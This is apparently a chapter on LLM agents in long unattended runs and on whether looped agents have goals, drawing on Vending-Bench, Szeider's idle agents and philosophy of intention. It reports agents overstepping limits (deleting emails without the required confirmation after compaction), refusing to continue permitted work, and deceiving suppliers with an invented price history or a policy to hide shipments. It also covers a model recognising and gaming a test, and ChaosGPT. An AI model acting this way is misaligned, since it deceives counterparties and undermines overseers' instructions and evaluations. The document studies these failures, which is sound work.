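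A firm that has completed 1,000 independent runs without a runaway can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, if each runaway lost $50,000, the average loss would be $150 per run, which is more than most runs cost. A hard limit that kept every loss below $20 would reduce the average to less than 6 cents per run.

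## What models do in long unattended runs

An agent that behaves sensibly for its first 50 steps may behave strangely at step 500. Its weights are the same, but the transcript has changed, and by then the model has written much of it.

### How earlier output affects later output

A language model produces text that is likely to follow its input. If the invoice agent's tenth reminder is curt, the eleventh is more likely to be curt too, because the tenth stays in the transcript as an example. Mistakes and repetition can reinforce themselves in the same way. After five identical failed ledger queries, a sixth is a likely continuation.

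Meanwhile, the original instructions become a smaller part of the input. With the earlier example values, a 100-token rule about politeness makes up 2% of the transcript at the start and about 0.05% after 100 steps. These percentages don't measure the rule's influence, because a model can still follow a rule that makes up very little of its input. But the input also contains more and more text that may lead the model away from the rule.

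Compaction can remove an instruction altogether. Orchestrators usually keep the developer's instructions in full, but a rule that a user adds mid-run is part of the text the model summarises. Suppose the firm's manager writes at step 20 that one customer must not receive a reminder because the two firms are negotiating. If the summary at step 60 mentions only the invoices still to be handled, no later call or summary will include the rule. A rule with a 95% chance of surviving each summary has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

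In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent began deleting messages from an email inbox after Yue had told it to ask for confirmation before changing anything. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was missing from the summary. An orchestrator can prevent this by storing such rules separately and adding them to every call. For deletions and payments, requiring confirmation in code is safer.

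### A long task with nothing to plan

Long runs can fail because of a bad plan, missing knowledge or a slip in carrying out a good plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the slips. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word has the value −12, the right answer is 28.

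The researchers first ran seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families without written reasoning. Five were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of having made no mistakes would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy fell as the run went on. The researchers checked only whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, so one wrong total did not make all later totals count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history they had written and varied the share of wrong answers in it. At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further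 as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

Larger models coped much better with long runs, but not with earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns were correct, and clearly worse when those turns contained errors. This may be because larger models are better at continuing the pattern in their input, which here includes mistakes.

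Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before each answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training that rewards correct results may weaken these models' tendency to continue whatever came before, and each turn starts fairly fresh because the transcript leaves out the intermediate steps from earlier turns. Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect. Asking them to check their own answers did not fully remove it either, but deleting earlier turns from the transcript helped.

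Reasoning also let models do far more in a single response. The largest number of words a model could total at once with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without writing out their reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six words.

The test asks models to add up numbers, which an agent could do with a calculator, and the scoring gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake, which real agents can often do. However, the researchers also report self-conditioning in three more realistic agent tests, which cover household tasks, web research and online shopping. The finding about reasoning models matters more for current agents, since most of them use such models, but the researchers tested it only on one model family and one very simple task.

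### The vending machine breakdowns

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business settings, built a less artificial test called *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It orders stock by email, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. Each call received only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, although the agent could save notes and search them. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens.

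Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run made no sales and ended with $476, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

Most of these breakdowns began when the agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. Waiting until later that day would have solved the problem. In Sonnet's worst run, the model instead declared the business closed, reported a cybercrime to the FBI when the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, and then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent increasingly extreme legal threats, including one with a one-second deadline.

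The orchestrator contributed to this by adding a message telling the model to continue its mission whenever a response contained no tool call, so the model could not end the run by declaring it over. Each refusal went into the transcript, followed by the same message, and Sonnet's replies grew stranger until one cited the laws of physics. An ordinary agent loop would have stopped at the first refusal.

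In one run, o3-mini wrote that it would use the waiting tool to move to the next day, but did not produce the tool call. It continued without a working tool call for about 1,300 messages, until the run reached its cap. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a breakdown in another run. It gave up at message 245 and later began writing a story about a despondent agent that checks its inbox and notices the date on a delivery email. The model then restocked the machine and made some sales.

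Backlund and Petersson argue that a growing transcript can't be the whole explanation. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token history filled up, when its input was no longer growing. With GPT-4o mini, agents that received 10,000 tokens of history also did better than agents that received more.

They also report a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped, but this figure depends heavily on one model. It uses one pair of averages for each of nine models, and it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory was full. Even the higher figure doesn't show that full memory caused the breakdowns, because a model that uses fewer messages per simulated day would tend to reach both points later. The individual transcripts are better evidence, and they suggest that the misread delivery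 dates were the cause.

### A simulated year with the models of 2026

Those models are now old, and the newest ones rarely fail this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now cheat or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is its bank balance at the end. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline.

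The table gives average balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September.

| Model | Developer | Balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

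Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times the best model's balance. This figure was not measured, and the one person who tried the original test earned less than Sonnet. The differences between current models seem to depend more on buying well than on staying coherent, since the leading models stand out for finding good prices.

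An agent can behave consistently and still behave badly. Opus 5.5 invented a price history to get a discount from a new supplier, multiplying the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes, as a policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Notes help an agent stay consistent over thousands of messages, but they can preserve bad decisions as well as good ones, because later calls receive the notes as part of their input.

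Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper and came 12th. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. Some of this suspicion was justified, because the test includes dishonest suppliers. But the result may be a poor guide to how the same model would run a real shop.

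In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses without human help and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and lost the least, an average of $89 per business. The five Claude businesses made 11 sales and lost about $203 each. These losses are weak evidence of a breakdown, since many new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days.

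### Agents without a task

Unlike the vending machine agents, those in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) were told in the system prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. After every response, the orchestrator called the model again with the full history, and the last response served as a private note for the next cycle. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. Six models each did three runs of ten cycles.

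Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven of them, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent started with ant colonies and devised a search algorithm in which some trails repel the simulated ants. It wrote code for the algorithm and found four faults by tracing through the code, which it had no way to run. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by looking at its stored notes. In the other seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

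The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 became projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 became philosophy, while Grok 4 produced one run of each kind. Some consistency between runs of the same model is to be expected, because Szeider set the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, between 0 and 0.2. At such low settings, repeated runs tend to start alike, and each later cycle builds on that start.

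The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", told it to choose topics proactively and ended with "Enjoy!", so it was not neutral either. The operator's replies also steered some runs. When an Opus agent asked about winning conditions, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent then wrote about how finite time creates meaning.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. Szeider attributes the behaviour to training on human text and does not claim that the agents are conscious or self-aware. Szeider also had the six models rate how much experience the agent in each history had, on a scale from 1 to 10. The same histories received scores from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated them, which is a good reason for caution.

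Two models can also supply each other's input. The system card for Claude Opus 4, published by Anthropic in May 2025, describes 200 30-turn conversations between two copies of the model with no assigned task. In at least 90% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then typically moved on to effusive thanks and spiritual themes, and some conversations ended in emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The model also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave it a specific role or task.

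An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many different starting points. For example, let *w* be the warmth of a message, and suppose each reply keeps 80% of the previous message's warmth and adds 2 points of its own:

*w*ₙ₊₁ = 0.8*w*ₙ + 2

Whatever the warmth of the first message, *w* approaches 10, because a message with a warmth of 10 gets an equally warm reply. A slight tendency towards friendliness, too small to notice in a single reply, can therefore dominate a long exchange. A person in the conversation would normally interrupt this pattern by changing the subject.

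Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. It was not confident that the statements and preferences it observed revealed anything meaningful about the model's welfare or moral status. The end point seems to depend on the model, since GPT-5 and o3 never settled on philosophy in Szeider's results. The next section discusses whether any of this behaviour amounts to having goals.

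### Repeated steps in teams of agents

Most deployed systems have a task, and they fail in more ordinary ways. Cemri, Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025) classified the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. Repeated steps accounted for 15.7% of the failures, failure to recognise that the task was complete for 12.4%, and lost context for 2.8%. More than a quarter of the failures could therefore keep a run going longer than necessary. The runs used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the shares may be quite different now.

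*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to newer models. Repetition was again the most common problem for all three models tested, with 86 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. However, the paper's overall percentages match Berkeley's to the decimal, so they are probably copied and shouldn't count as an independent replication.

Repetition did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. An agent can have a good reason to repeat a step, such as checking a file again after editing it. A rule that stopped every run with a repeated step would have stopped most of the successful runs, which is why the detectors described earlier also check for unchanged results.

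*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later classification, covers agents that each keep their own private context. It argues that step repetition and lost conversation history, as the Berkeley researchers define them, require a shared process and so do not arise in such teams. That may be true of repetition between agents, but each agent still needs its own safeguards. The o3-mini agent in Vending-Bench repeated itself for 1,300 messages in its own transcript.

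### Long runs that succeed

The million-step puzzle run and the best runs on Vending-Bench 2 show that length alone does not make a system fail. Neither design relies on a growing record of the model's own output. The puzzle system gave each call only the current position and the previous move, and voting removed most errors before they could enter the next prompt. The vending agents have notes and reminders, and they can check their records against the actual stock and bank balance.

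These features probably help but are not sufficient. The agents in the first Vending-Bench could also save notes and check their stock, and they still broke down. Andon Labs changed the models, the tools and the rules between the two versions, so the scores can't be used to determine how much each change contributed. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning models account for some of the improvement.

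METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of the tasks, which are mostly in software. In March 2025, METR estimated that this horizon was doubling about every seven months and put it at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was almost five hours, which is faster growth than the original trend but has a very wide margin of error. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can run unattended, since an agent may finish a five-hour task in much less time.

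Sinha and colleagues show how small improvements per step can produce such growth. Solving the earlier formula for independent steps, *p*ⁿ, for the number of steps gives the length *H* that an agent can complete with an overall success rate of *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% this rises to 693 steps. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete at the same odds, although an improvement from 99.8% to 99.9% would hardly show up in a test of single steps.

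An even chance of success is too low for many unattended jobs. By the same formula, the longest task a model can complete 99% of the time is about 1/69 as long as the one it completes half the time. If human working time stands in for the number of steps, a five-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to a little over four minutes at 99%. Agents would do better than this if they notice and repair their own mistakes, and worse if their mistakes lead to more mistakes.

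## Does running in a loop give a system goals or intentions?

The o3-mini agent in Vending-Bench kept responding long after its last working tool call. The orchestrator kept calling it, which is a simpler explanation for its persistence than that it wanted something, as a person who persisted that long presumably would.

The fact that a program calls a model repeatedly and carries out the tool calls in its responses is not enough to conclude that the system has goals or intentions, though such a system may still have them. Some philosophers argue that certain agents have beliefs and desires, but they base this on what those systems store and how the model uses it, not on how long the systems run.

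### Replacing the model

Take the invoice agent's ten-line orchestrator, remove the step limit and replace the language model with this function:

```
def call_model(transcript):
    return tool_call("get_ledger_entry", "INV-1043")
```

A function that ignores its input and always requests the same ledger entry would keep the loop running forever, because the orchestrator would find a tool call in every response. Nothing in the function could plausibly count as a desire, but its step count would look just like a stuck agent's, so endless running is not evidence of desire.

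Endless running is evidence against most goals a system might have, because those goals make an endless run less likely. A system whose goal was to draft forty reminders, for example, would stop once it had saved them. Only a goal with no end point, such as staying in operation, would make an endless run more likely, and the one-line function shows that a system can run endlessly without such a goal.

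Conversely, the model could stay while a clerk does the orchestrator's work, looking up each ledger entry, pasting in the result and pressing Enter. If the model receives the same text and the software samples its output in the same way, the responses are the same. Any sign of a goal in the automated run would therefore also appear in the clerk's version. It could matter that results return to the model and affect its next output, whether software or a clerk returns them.

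The argument can't show that the original system had no goals, because replacing the model removes the part most likely to contribute one. Similarly, a machine could make a pair of artificial legs walk without any purpose, but that wouldn't show that people have no reason for walking to the shops.

### Where a goal might be

When people say that an agent has a goal, they may mean any of several things.

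| Place | Example at the invoice firm | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's mind | The manager wants customers to pay | Change the manager's mind |
| The prompt | "Draft a reminder for every unpaid invoice" | Edit the text |
| The evaluator's condition | Every unpaid invoice has a saved draft | Edit the check |
| The model's trained dispositions | A tendency to complete tasks and avoid threats | Retrain or replace the model |
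| The whole system | A tendency to get drafts saved despite obstacles | Change any part the tendency depends on |

A run can meet the evaluator's condition without helping the manager, for example by saving forty blank drafts. The prompt and the condition are also goals only in the sense that a shopping list is one, since they record what someone thinks should happen but have no desires of their own.

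Trained dispositions are harder to inspect than text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for beliefs, desires and intentions by examining the model's internal representations and dispositions to act. The evidence on preferences is mixed. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour and found that the two agreed only for certain models, and more clearly in some conditions than in others. In a second experiment, the models' responses were generally inconsistent when the researchers varied the test.

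### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, shows how easily people can mistake a goal written by a user for the program's own. The user entered a name and role for the agent, a main objective and up to five sub-goals. GPT-4 broke the objective into smaller tasks, and the program carried them out with tools such as web search and file storage, returning the results to the model. People used it to compare headphones, outline a podcast and invent recipes.

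ChaosGPT was an AutoGPT agent whose user told it to "destroy humanity". Its other objectives were to establish global dominance, cause chaos, control people through manipulation and attain immortality. It reportedly researched nuclear weapons and disparaged humankind on Twitter.

The aim of destroying humanity came from the user who typed it, not from the loop, since the same kind of loop had compared headphones for someone else. The typed text did steer the run, which searched for information about weapons rather than headphones. But the user was probably staging a stunt, in which case nobody wanted the outcome described in the prompt.

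AutoGPT agents often got stuck repeating one subtask. Developers attributed this to the program's poor memory of what it had already done. That explains the repetition better than obsession does, though an agent that ran the same search forty times might have looked obsessed.

### Intention as commitment

Whether a system can have intentions depends on what an intention is. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the most influential account of intentions as plans. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he describes people as "planning creatures" who settle in advance what they will do. Desires don't settle this, since someone can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that there isn't time for both. Intending to do both would be irrational, because a person's intentions have to fit together into a plan that they could carry out if their beliefs are true.

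Bratman's 1987 book adds two further requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises. An intention resists reconsideration, so the person does not constantly reopen the question. It also leads to reasoning about means. Someone who intends an end and believes a step is necessary for it should either intend the step or give up the end. According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, plans usually start out sketchy and people fill in the details when the time comes.

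At the invoice firm, a timed job emails the same reminder to a fixed list of customers at six every morning. It is very persistent, but it never works out how to achieve anything or rules out an option. The fixed chain follows a plan, but the developer made it. If the ledger is offline, the chain doesn't look for another way to find out who has paid.

The agent comes closer to having intentions. It can write out a list of forty invoices, work through them in later steps and find another way when a lookup fails. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a design for artificial agents in which plans limit how much further reasoning is necessary. The list plays the same role if it narrows what the agent considers next. But the commitment can be fragile, because when compaction drops a rule from the transcript, the agent stops following it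 without any reason to reconsider.

A system also doesn't have an intention just because it states one. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things their deployment doesn't allow them to do. Suppose the invoice agent's closing message is "I will check these accounts again on Friday", but nothing in the system will start a run on Friday. If the orchestrator instead saves a note and sets a timer, and the model acts on the note on Friday, the system has something much more like an intention. The orchestrator has supplied persistence over time, which is part of what Bratman's account requires. Adding tools would not have the same effect. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which also draws on Bratman, argues that a system doesn't become more agentic just because it can perform more actions.

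### The intentional stance

*Agents and Philosophy*, an online introduction, lists the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer can use the laws of physics (the physical stance), the system's design or purpose (the design stance), or beliefs and desires that would make its behaviour rational (the intentional stance). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes Dennett's example of a chess program, whose next move is often easiest to predict by supposing that the program "wants" to protect its queen.

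The intentional stance is misleading for the timed job. An observer who supposes that the job wants customers to pay will expect it to skip those who paid yesterday, but it emails them anyway. The design stance correctly predicts those emails and the order of steps in the fixed chain, though supposing that the model is trying to be polite may help to predict the wording of a reminder.

The agent is different because nobody can predict its next tool call by reading the ten lines of its orchestrator. An observer who supposes that it is trying to find out who has paid can expect it to search by the customer's name after two amounts fail to match. This way of predicting works less well when an agent breaks down. An observer who assumed that the vending machine agent wanted profit would not have predicted that it would report a $2 fee to the FBI.

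Philosophers disagree about what it proves when attributing goals to a system successfully predicts its behaviour. Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the system's actual nature. Others class Dennett as an interpretationist, who holds that having beliefs and desires is just behaving in a way that those beliefs and desires make sense of. On that reading, an agent whose behaviour fits a goal well enough has the goal, and there is no further fact to discover.

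On either reading, an observer's impression that a system has goals is not enough to show that it does. Freire and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which viewers saw pursuit, conflict and fear in an animation of moving triangles and circles. Attributing goals to a system has to predict its behaviour better than a simpler description does, and for the shapes it would not.

### Would it act differently?

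*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Its example of a system that produces a useful result by accident is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability *p* and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

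*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, this is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left. If someone moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It should also go left if *q* stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. A clockwork toy that always turns right would succeed as often as the mouse in the original setting, so success alone doesn't distinguish them, but the toy would keep turning right after either change.

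The firm could run a similar test by swapping the effects of two tools, so that `save_draft` deletes a draft and `delete_draft` saves one. Each tool's result would still report accurately what happened. The timed job uses neither tool, so it would be unaffected. The fixed chain would keep calling `save_draft` and lose every reminder. The one-line function would keep requesting INV-1043. The agent might switch tools after the first result reports that the draft was deleted. If it did this reliably, and also adapted to other changes, that would be good evidence that its actions are directed at getting drafts saved.

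The answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a heater started cooling the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, the fixed chain is an agent only when the system includes a developer who would notice the missing drafts and rewrite the code.

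The definition is hard to apply to language models. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent after training, because it no longer adapts. A language model's weights don't change during a run either, which seems to exclude the invoice agent. But they count humans as agents because people adapt when told of a change, and the model's output can also change when the transcript describes one. An observer could call this a new policy or the same policy with new input. The second description would be a poor reason to exclude the agent, since a person's response to news might also follow from fixed dispositions.

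A single adaptation also doesn't show how general the adaptation is. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. The same question arises about the vending machine agent that invented a price history to get a discount. If it did so even with a supplier who held the real records, a learned bargaining habit would be a better explanation than a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues warn that for current models the question may not have a definite answer.

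### The case that some agents have desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in detail in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing language agents have beliefs and desires. In a language agent, a program gives a model the means to observe, remember and plan. They compare the model to a person's cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but is not the person. On this view, the question is whether the whole system has goals, so it doesn't matter whether the model has any when nothing is calling it.

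Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is an agent with a written backstory. The program records what the agent observes in a file called the memory stream, and each night the model writes a plan for the next day based on the agent's long-term goals and important memories. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like, then used the answers to plan the party.

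Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then check this kind of system against the main theories of belief and desire:

| Theory | What a desire is | Does the party planner have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism (Fodor) | An internal state with content and causal powers that fits everyday psychology | Yes, a sentence in the memory stream |
| Dispositionalism (Stalnaker) | A disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true | Yes, it acts in ways that lead to a party |
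| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | Behaving in a way that the desire makes rational | Yes, the invitations make sense |
| Functionalism (Lewis) | Whatever state plays the role that everyday psychology gives to desire | Yes, the stored goal plays it |
| Hedonic theory | A disposition to feel pleasure when something seems to be the case | Not unless it is conscious |

The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on any one theory. Most of the theories are also older than language models, so nobody designed them to include these systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not claim proof, and they accept that theories developed with people in mind may leave out some further condition. But they argue that anyone who proposes one must give a good reason other than wanting to exclude machines.

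The substitution argument doesn't refute this view. If the one-line function replaced the model, the sentence about the party would still be in the file, but it would no longer affect what the agent does, so it would not be a desire on any of these theories. The system could also have a goal even if neither the loop nor the model has one, just as a thermometer, a switch and a heater can together keep a room at 20 degrees, though none of them can alone.

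Kenton and colleagues likewise note that parts which are not agents can combine into a goal-directed system. In one of their examples from reinforcement learning, a component called the actor chooses actions on the advice of another, the critic, which predicts rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, and the actor's only objective is to follow the critic's advice. A coarser model, which is also accurate, contains a single agent that tries to influence the world to get rewards.

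However, the English sentences in an agent's memory can be misleading. Suppose a programmer changes the storage code to save the opposite of each goal and reverse it when reading it back. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the goal written in its file is now that there be no party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that a sentence's role in the system determines its meaning, so the agent still wants the party. This defence is reasonable, but it means nobody can establish what an agent wants just by reading its files.

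A more serious objection is that many agents don't behave consistently enough to count as having goals. In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that agents inherit the unpredictability of their models, even with additions such as external memory, and that people should not presume agents can sustain coherent goals. This objection applies more to agents that drift or break down than to the party planner. The answer may therefore differ between systems, and even between runs of the same system.

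Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list AutoGPT as another possible language agent. If it qualifies, ChaosGPT may have had a desire to destroy humanity, at least in the functional sense. A supporter could accept this, since a functional desire can be short-lived and completely ineffective. But some readers will doubt that "desire" is the right word for something that began when a user filled in a form.

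### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, instead explain this behaviour as role-play, in which a dialogue agent acts but "doesn't act *for itself*". A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, and that text is full of characters with goals and fears. A prompt that describes a helpful assistant leads the model to continue as such a character would. If the conversation turns to a threat of shutdown, the model may continue as a character who wants to survive, because such characters are common in stories about AI.

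Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to argue that a model is not committed to any one character. A person answering the questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a model told to think of an object just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without having picked anything. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the response, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

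This fits ChaosGPT well, because the user's text described a villain and the model continued in that role. It also helps explain why agents with no assigned task, such as Szeider's, behaved so differently depending on the model and the prompt.

The account is weaker for current agents. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which are trained only to predict text, and they say it is unclear how well the account applies after reinforcement learning. Developers now train models extensively to complete tasks, which may create dispositions that hold across many roles.

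The other reason is orchestration itself. Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that the agent could keep to one object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the player. Agents that save notes and plans do this routinely. Once the invoice agent has written "leave this customer until the dispute is settled" in a file that every later call includes, regenerating a response is much less likely to produce a different plan. If the character keeps its plans for weeks and carries them out with real tools, we should expect much the same behavior from the system whether the note commits the model or, as a defender of role play could argue, only the character. Shanahan and colleagues themselves write that this distinction starts to look "a little moot" when the role play affects the world.

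The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies having claimed that systems built on language models cannot have beliefs. His point was that the word "belief" is misleading for a bare model, which does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, but needs fewer caveats as developers add images, tools and a body. For example, a simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water, but the invoice agent can check whether a customer has paid and change what it does as a result, so talk of its beliefs is somewhat more appropriate.

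Both sides therefore agree that adding the right components to a model can make a difference to whether it has goals or intentions, but there is still little evidence on how much. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* makes this point about memory, tools and action in particular, and also warns that models' statements about themselves are weak evidence.

### Harm and responsibility without intent

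A system can do harm whether or not it has goals or intentions. Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and that capacity is enough to cause harm. The ledger agent was expensive because nothing stopped it, and an intent to cause damage would not have raised the cost. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about role play. If an agent tricks someone into sending real money to a real account, that person loses the money even if the agent was only playing a part.

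People can also be to blame for harm they did not intend. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a drunk driver who accidentally kills someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which someone paid to pump water into a house's cistern realises that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. This person doesn't want to harm the inhabitants, but still poisons them intentionally. Bratman's theory allows for this because, under it, judgments of responsibility can affect which actions count as intentional without changing the account of what the person intended.

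These cases have parallels among the people who build and run agents. An operator who gives an agent write access to billing records and sets no spending limit is careless, like the driver. An operator who sees an alert that the agent is corrupting records, but leaves it running because the job is nearly finished, is more like the person at the pump. A user who asks an agent to cause harm, and means it, intends that harm whether or not the agent does. The orchestrator's developer may share the blame if the retry loop had no limit, and so may the model's developer if training produced the harmful tendency.

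Even if the agent had desires, that would do little to reduce the operator's responsibility for what it does. Dogs have desires, and an owner who lets an aggressive dog run loose is still responsible if it bites someone. Freire and colleagues define moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. A functional desire to finish the invoices is far from meeting that definition. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy, within objectives and limits that people set.

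An investigator may still need to know what a run was directed at. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines intention for this purpose, drawing on Bratman's theory but not trying to model a system's states of mind. The swapped-tools test could also help. If the invoice agent deleted customer records and would have found another way to delete them had the first failed, the investigator should look for the cause in the prompt, the evaluator's condition or the model's training. If the deletions were a side effect of clearing space for drafts, the fault more likely lies in the permissions the firm gave the agent.

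## Measuring how goal-directed these systems are

The swapped-tools test gives a yes-or-no answer, but an agent may pursue a goal reliably in one setting and only weakly in another. Researchers have therefore tried to quantify goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of an outcome explains a system's behaviour. Such a measure may help show how much of an agent's persistence comes from its model and how much from the loop around it, but it can't settle whether the agent has intentions in the philosophical sense.

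### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a measure. An observer proposes a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value, and predicts the system's choices by assuming it pursues high values with some level of skill. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is how much the best such prediction beats random guessing.

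For each average value that the system could achieve, the observer takes the most random behaviour that achieves it. The prediction then assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its skill. For one choice among *k* actions,

MEG = max over *m* of the average of [ln *m*(*a*) − ln(1/*k*)]

where *m* is one of these predicted behaviours and *m*(*a*) is the probability it gives to the action *a* that the system takes. The average is over the system's actual behaviour.

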